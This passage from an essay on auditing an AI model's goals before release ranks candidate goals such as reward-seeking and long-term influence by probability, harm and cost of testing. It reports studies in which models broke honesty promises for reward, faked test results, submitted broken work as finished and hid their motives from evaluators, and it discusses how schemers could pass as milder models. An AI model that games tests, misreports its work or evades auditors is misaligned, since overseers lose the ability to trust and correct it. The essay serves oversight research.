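Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran a more elaborate version on copies of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its training. They trained two copies from each point on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grading program that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who valued honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. Late in o3's training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

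The documents had to describe a disagreement between the grader and another party. In preliminary trials, they described only one party's wishes, and the models assumed that the others agreed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leaders must want it too. An auditor who only tells an assistant what the grader likes could run into the same problem.

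Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model that wants high grades for their own sake from one that wants them in order to protect some other goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an experiment that might tell them apart. In these "honest tests", developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants only reward should accept, even though this reveals its motive. A model that wants to stay in use should refuse, to hide its motive. Well-behaved models would refuse too, so a refusal is informative only about a model that has already been shown to care about grades. If such an offer took one day to arrange and settled whether the assistant wanted a high grade, the average search would take 3.1 days instead of 5.6.

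The offer works only if the model believes it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that AIs capable of greatly speeding up AI research will learn from experience when developers have lied to them about rewards. A company that broke its promises would therefore no longer be able to use this experiment.

### Assistants that recognise the experiment

Telling an assistant that its work is ungraded takes little effort, but the assistant may not believe it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Højmark and colleagues give an example of a model reasoning that it should side with users over the grader because graders would reward that.

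Suppose an assistant that wants long-term influence recognises the ungraded experiment as a test half the time, and then goes on altering tests as before. If the auditors see no change in behaviour, the probability that the assistant wants long-term influence falls from 5% to 0.025/0.525 = 4.8%. If they do see a change, it rises to 0.025/0.475 = 5.3%. The experiment would still help the auditors distinguish the goal of a high grade from the goals of a pleased user or least effort, but they would learn almost nothing about long-term influence, the most dangerous candidate.

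A model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a trap. Partly to avoid this, Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into their models. Their method is a better choice when auditors suspect that a model is a capable schemer. But it requires writing documents and retraining copies of the model, which would probably take more than a day and a half, so in this case the auditors would need a reason to use it other than shortening the search.

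### Adding the harm

The quickest order puts long-term influence last, although it is by far the most harmful goal to miss. Suppose the harm from missing each goal is 20 units for a high grade, 5 for a pleased user, 2 for least effort and 1,000 for long-term influence. Multiplying each goal's score by its harm exactly reverses the order.

| Candidate goal | Probability ÷ days | Harm if missed | Probability × harm ÷ days |
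|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term influence | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 |
| A high grade | 0.075 | 20 | 1.5 |
| A pleased user | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Least effort | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The new order reduces the expected harm from an interrupted audit. If there is a 1% chance each day that the company ends the audit and releases the assistant, the expected harm is about 9.5 units with the quickest order and 6.4 with the new one. But the average search takes 16.9 days instead of 6.1, because the auditors nearly always spend the first ten days on a goal the assistant doesn't have.

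Starting with the ungraded experiment is a good compromise. If the assistant's behaviour changes, the auditors test whether its goal is long-term influence and then whether it is a high grade. If the behaviour doesn't change, they test whether the goal is to please the user and then whether it is to minimise effort. The expected harm is 6.7 units, only slightly above the minimum, and the search takes 9.9 days.

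The auditors could safely skip the ten-day experiment if the other three, which take nine days in total, never erred. If those three ruled out their candidates, only long-term influence would be left. But an assistant that wanted long-term influence would work hard for high grades, so it could easily pass for one that wanted only high grades. The auditors would then report the milder goal and stop looking.

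### Experiments that miss

The ten-day experiment must also be able to detect the goal it tests for. Suppose the experiment for a high grade detects that goal 90% of the time when it is present. Blackwell's rule for fallible searches then lowers the goal's score from 1.5 to 1.35. Long-term influence stays in first place only if its own experiment has a detection rate above 1.35/5 = 27%.

The 27% figure may not hold. In the audits of models with planted behaviours, success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, and those models were not adjusting their behaviour to suit the auditors. If the experiment detects long-term influence only 10% of the time, the auditors would learn very little from ten days of work with a negative result, which would lower the probability of that goal only from 5% to 4.5%.

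Improving the experiment first might be better. If five more days of preparation raised its detection rate from 10% to 80%, the preparation and experiment together would score 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.8/15 = 2.7, twice the score for a high grade. The severity of a goal is therefore a stronger reason to develop good experiments than to run a bad one immediately.

If the improved experiment also gives a positive result for 5% of assistants that don't have the goal of long-term influence, a positive result raises the probability that an assistant has this goal to only 0.04/0.0875 = 46%. That is more than enough reason to delay a release, but not enough to tell the public that the assistant is scheming.

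### Breadth and simplicity

Suppose the company also worries that its assistant exaggerates its results, hunts for scoring files and keeps working after users tell it to stop. Wanting a high grade might explain all three. If four of the six days for that candidate go into building graded and ungraded copies of the company's tasks, and the three other investigations need the same copies, each of the four investigations should count only one of those days. The candidate then needs 2 + 1 = 3 days, and its probability per day doubles to 0.15, the same as for the pleased-user candidate.

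Long-term influence seems even broader, since an assistant with that goal might imitate any of the others, but its breadth comes from complexity. Peirce preferred hypotheses that were general because they were simple. When their generality came from complexity, he thought inquirers should look more closely at the cost of testing them. Hardly any ordinary behaviour would count against long-term influence, so the failure of a cheap experiment would not help much in choosing the next one. The auditors would therefore have to justify giving this hypothesis priority by the harm such a goal could do.

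Peirce's advice on simplicity helps with designing the experiments. He suggested fitting an equation like y = a + bx + cx² + … one term at a time, asking first whether y has a constant term and then how it changes with x. Here y could be how often the assistant alters tests, and x the number of points at stake. The auditors would first ask whether it alters tests when no points are at stake, and then whether it does so more often as the number of points increases.

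*Why do models task game* describes a similar experiment on DeepSeek v4 Pro. Researchers asked the model to write a program that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six automatic tests wrongly required the program to say that 7 is not prime. The model faked the answer more often when failing one test meant scoring zero than when it could earn five sixths of the points honestly. As long as there was some partial credit, the amount made no difference. The simple hypothesis that cheating rises steadily with the points at stake was wrong, but the results suggested a better one, that the model was avoiding total failure.

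### What researchers expect

The probability of 0.45 for a high grade is a guess, and people who have thought about the question for years make very different guesses. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) asked what goals would drive a future AI that could do all the work of a research engineer. He, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland estimated how likely each kind of goal was to be prominent. Their figures can add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals.

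| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers really intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, such as gaining resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
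| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Kokotajlo's main argument for reward as the goal is that an AI that pursues anything else will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will correct this. One counterargument is that people also learn from rewards, yet few are obsessed with their own reward system. The forecasters' estimates for reward differ by a factor of ten.

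Substituting their figures for the 0.45 shows how much this matters. A high grade stays second in the ranking by harm at 50%, falls just behind the pleased user at 20%, and comes last at 5%. Long-term influence is first every time. A high grade at 0.45 would overtake it only if the probability of long-term influence fell below 1.5%, or if missing long-term influence were less than fifteen times as harmful as missing a high grade.

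Researchers disagree about both. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that training strengthens whatever motives lead to the behaviour it rewards, and that three kinds of motive could produce that behaviour equally well. An AI might seek reward, or something closely tied to it. It might be a schemer, which behaves well in training because it wants something it can get only by being deployed. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

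One argument for schemers is that many long-term goals would each lead to scheming, while only a few goals are closely tied to reward. In the comments, a reader objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. This is a good objection, since we can't infer from the number of possible goals how easily training would reach any of them. One argument against schemers is that an AI that simply wants reward doesn't have to work out each time how a good score would serve some distant plan, and training may favour the shorter reasoning. A patchwork may be faster still, but would do worse in unfamiliar situations.

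Redwood Research considers AIs that seek reward or deployment both more likely and safer than schemers. It might take little to satisfy such AIs, and one copy would report another's misconduct if that earned it a reward. Redwood still regards them as a serious danger, because they do good work only where somebody might check it. Safety research is hard to check, so a company that relied on these AIs for it could end up with convincing reports and unsafe systems. Anyone persuaded by this should put the harm of missing the high-grade goal well above 20. Above about 67, that goal would rank above long-term influence.

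Others doubt that altered tests reveal a goal at all. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, Nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in tests by the evaluator METR that METR could not give it a meaningful score, yet it hardly ever seemed to cheat in the blogger's daily programming. Nostalgebraist therefore distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts to new evidence, from reflexes, which persist even when evidence available to the model shows that they no longer serve any purpose. Nostalgebraist thinks the faults people encounter in everyday use are mostly reflexes.

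One of Højmark's co-authors replied that models adapt to what they think the grader wants, and that many people see cheating in ordinary coding. Nostalgebraist agreed that this happens in some contexts, so they still disagreed mainly about how common it is. One person's experience can't settle that, and the experiments on o3 can't either, because they used versions without safety training. Auditors would benefit from adding habit to their list and experimenting on the company's everyday tasks as well as on exam-like ones.

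*Why do models task game* reports evidence that cheating is not a simple habit, at least for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The model had to speed up a web page without changing its appearance. In one run it broke the appearance, noticed that the automatic check for this was switched off, and submitted the work as finished. When the researchers replayed the run from just before that decision with a message that the check was working again, the model stopped cheating. A message that the check was still off made little difference. The researchers also told DeepSeek v4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash that the project had been cancelled and no more work was needed. Both often kept working, which is hard to explain if they were trying to do as little work as possible.

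### Mixed and missing goals

All three forecasters gave at least an 80% probability to an AI having different goals in different situations, and the DeepSeek experiments support them. In one run of the web page task, the model stopped cheating when the researchers added a message that the check was working again. The same message didn't stop the cheating in another run with the same model and task, where the speed measurements were unreliable and the model rationalized that it had probably met the target. In that run, the model submitted the work in 73 of 96 replays without the message and in 55 of 57 with it.

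If the assistant may have several goals, the auditors can't stop at the first one they find. Running all four experiments takes nineteen days in any order, so the argument for the quickest search no longer applies. The ranking by probability, harm and days still applies, because it determines which goals the auditors will have looked for if they have to stop early.

The true goal may also be missing from the list. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting AIs to seek reward apply equally to some similar goals, such as being deployed. An experiment designed to detect one of these goals may miss another. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model does not account for how an AI's own reflection could change its motives in ways that would not be evident from its training record.

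Suppose the auditors reserve 10% for goals they haven't thought of and reduce the other probabilities in proportion. If experiments then rule out least effort, a pleased user and a high grade, the probability of long-term influence rises to 0.045/0.145 = 31% and that of the unlisted goals to 69%. The auditors should probably then reread the assistant's records for new ideas before they spend ten days testing for long-term influence.

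Auditors can also watch for earlier signs that a goal is missing from their list. Bou and colleagues treat it as a warning when new evidence widens their distribution over objectives, because the evidence may conflict or their assumptions about the objective may be wrong. Auditors with a short list could similarly write down, before each experiment, how probable each result would be under each candidate goal. If the results are repeatedly surprising under every candidate, the list is probably wrong.

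### Very large harms

Anyone can push a candidate to the top of the ranking by assuming it would do enough harm. Suppose somebody proposes a goal with a probability of one in a million, a harm of a billion units and a ten-day experiment. Its score would be 100, twenty times that of long-term influence, so the auditors would have to test it first, unless someone else proposed a goal with even greater assumed harm.

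Peirce advised against spending time on questions "concerning which facts are scanty and not to be gathered." His advice rules out candidates that no experiment could detect, since their score is zero however much harm we assume, but not those with a small chance of detection. The auditors could also cap the harm at 1,000 units, which would reduce the new goal's score to 0.0001. A cap keeps the audit manageable, but it treats all harms above it as equally bad, and somebody has to decide where to set it.

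The less extreme figures are unreliable too. If missing long-term influence would do 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, its score would be 0.5 and it would fall to third place. Nobody can estimate such a harm to within a factor of ten. The auditors can start with the ungraded experiment in either case, because it gives the quickest search and its expected harm is close to the lowest at 1,000 units. If the assistant doesn't recognise the experiment, the auditors need to agree on how bad long-term influence would be only if the assistant's behaviour changes, which happens half the time.

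### Peirce on theory and practice

Adding harm to the ranking takes it beyond what Peirce intended. When he discussed the utility of knowledge in the 1902 drafts, he generally meant its utility to science. A pre-release audit deliberately combines theory and practice, which Peirce warned against because he feared that each would corrupt the other, as Hungerford (2016) explains in *Charles S. Peirce's Conservative Progressivism*.

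Peirce illustrated the difference with a general who must win a battle. If the only hope is to take a certain position at once, with no time to scout it, the general ought logically to believe that it can be taken. With more time, the same belief might be foolhardy. Scientists are in both situations at once. As members of a community that outlives them, they can wait five centuries before accepting a hypothesis, but as individuals they must be ready to test it the next morning.

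Auditors with a release date can't wait, as the community can, or put off the decision, as researchers in Shaw's luxury science can. Suppose they have ten days, and that an assistant seeking long-term influence would be mistaken for one seeking a high grade. Spending nine days on the other three candidates would give them a 95% chance of naming the right goal, but would prevent only 0.4 + 1.5 + 9 = 10.9 units of expected harm. Spending all ten days on long-term influence would give them a 5% chance of finding the goal, but would prevent 50 units. A scientist who wanted to explain the altered tests should choose the first plan, and a company deciding whether to release the assistant should choose the second.

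One more day would remove the conflict if the list of goals is complete and the assistant doesn't recognise the experiments. The auditors could start with the ungraded experiment. If the assistant's behaviour changed, they would spend the other ten days testing for long-term influence, and a negative result would leave a high grade as the only candidate goal. If its behaviour didn't change, they would need at most three more days. Peirce's advice about choosing experiments that need few resources, sharing work between them and splitting the possibilities helps with either purpose, because it is about how to find things out. His patience and his neglect of harm don't suit an audit.

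The general's reasoning would be dangerous in an audit. A manager could use it to argue that everyone should proceed on the belief that the assistant is safe, because the company can't otherwise meet its release date. But the general has to act at once or lose the battle, while the company can usually postpone the release. Hungerford's account of Peirce also suggests that the auditors should write down their probabilities and harms before the experiments begin, and that somebody else should decide about the release. Otherwise, a team that wants to release on Friday may find reasons on Thursday to lower its probability of long-term influence.
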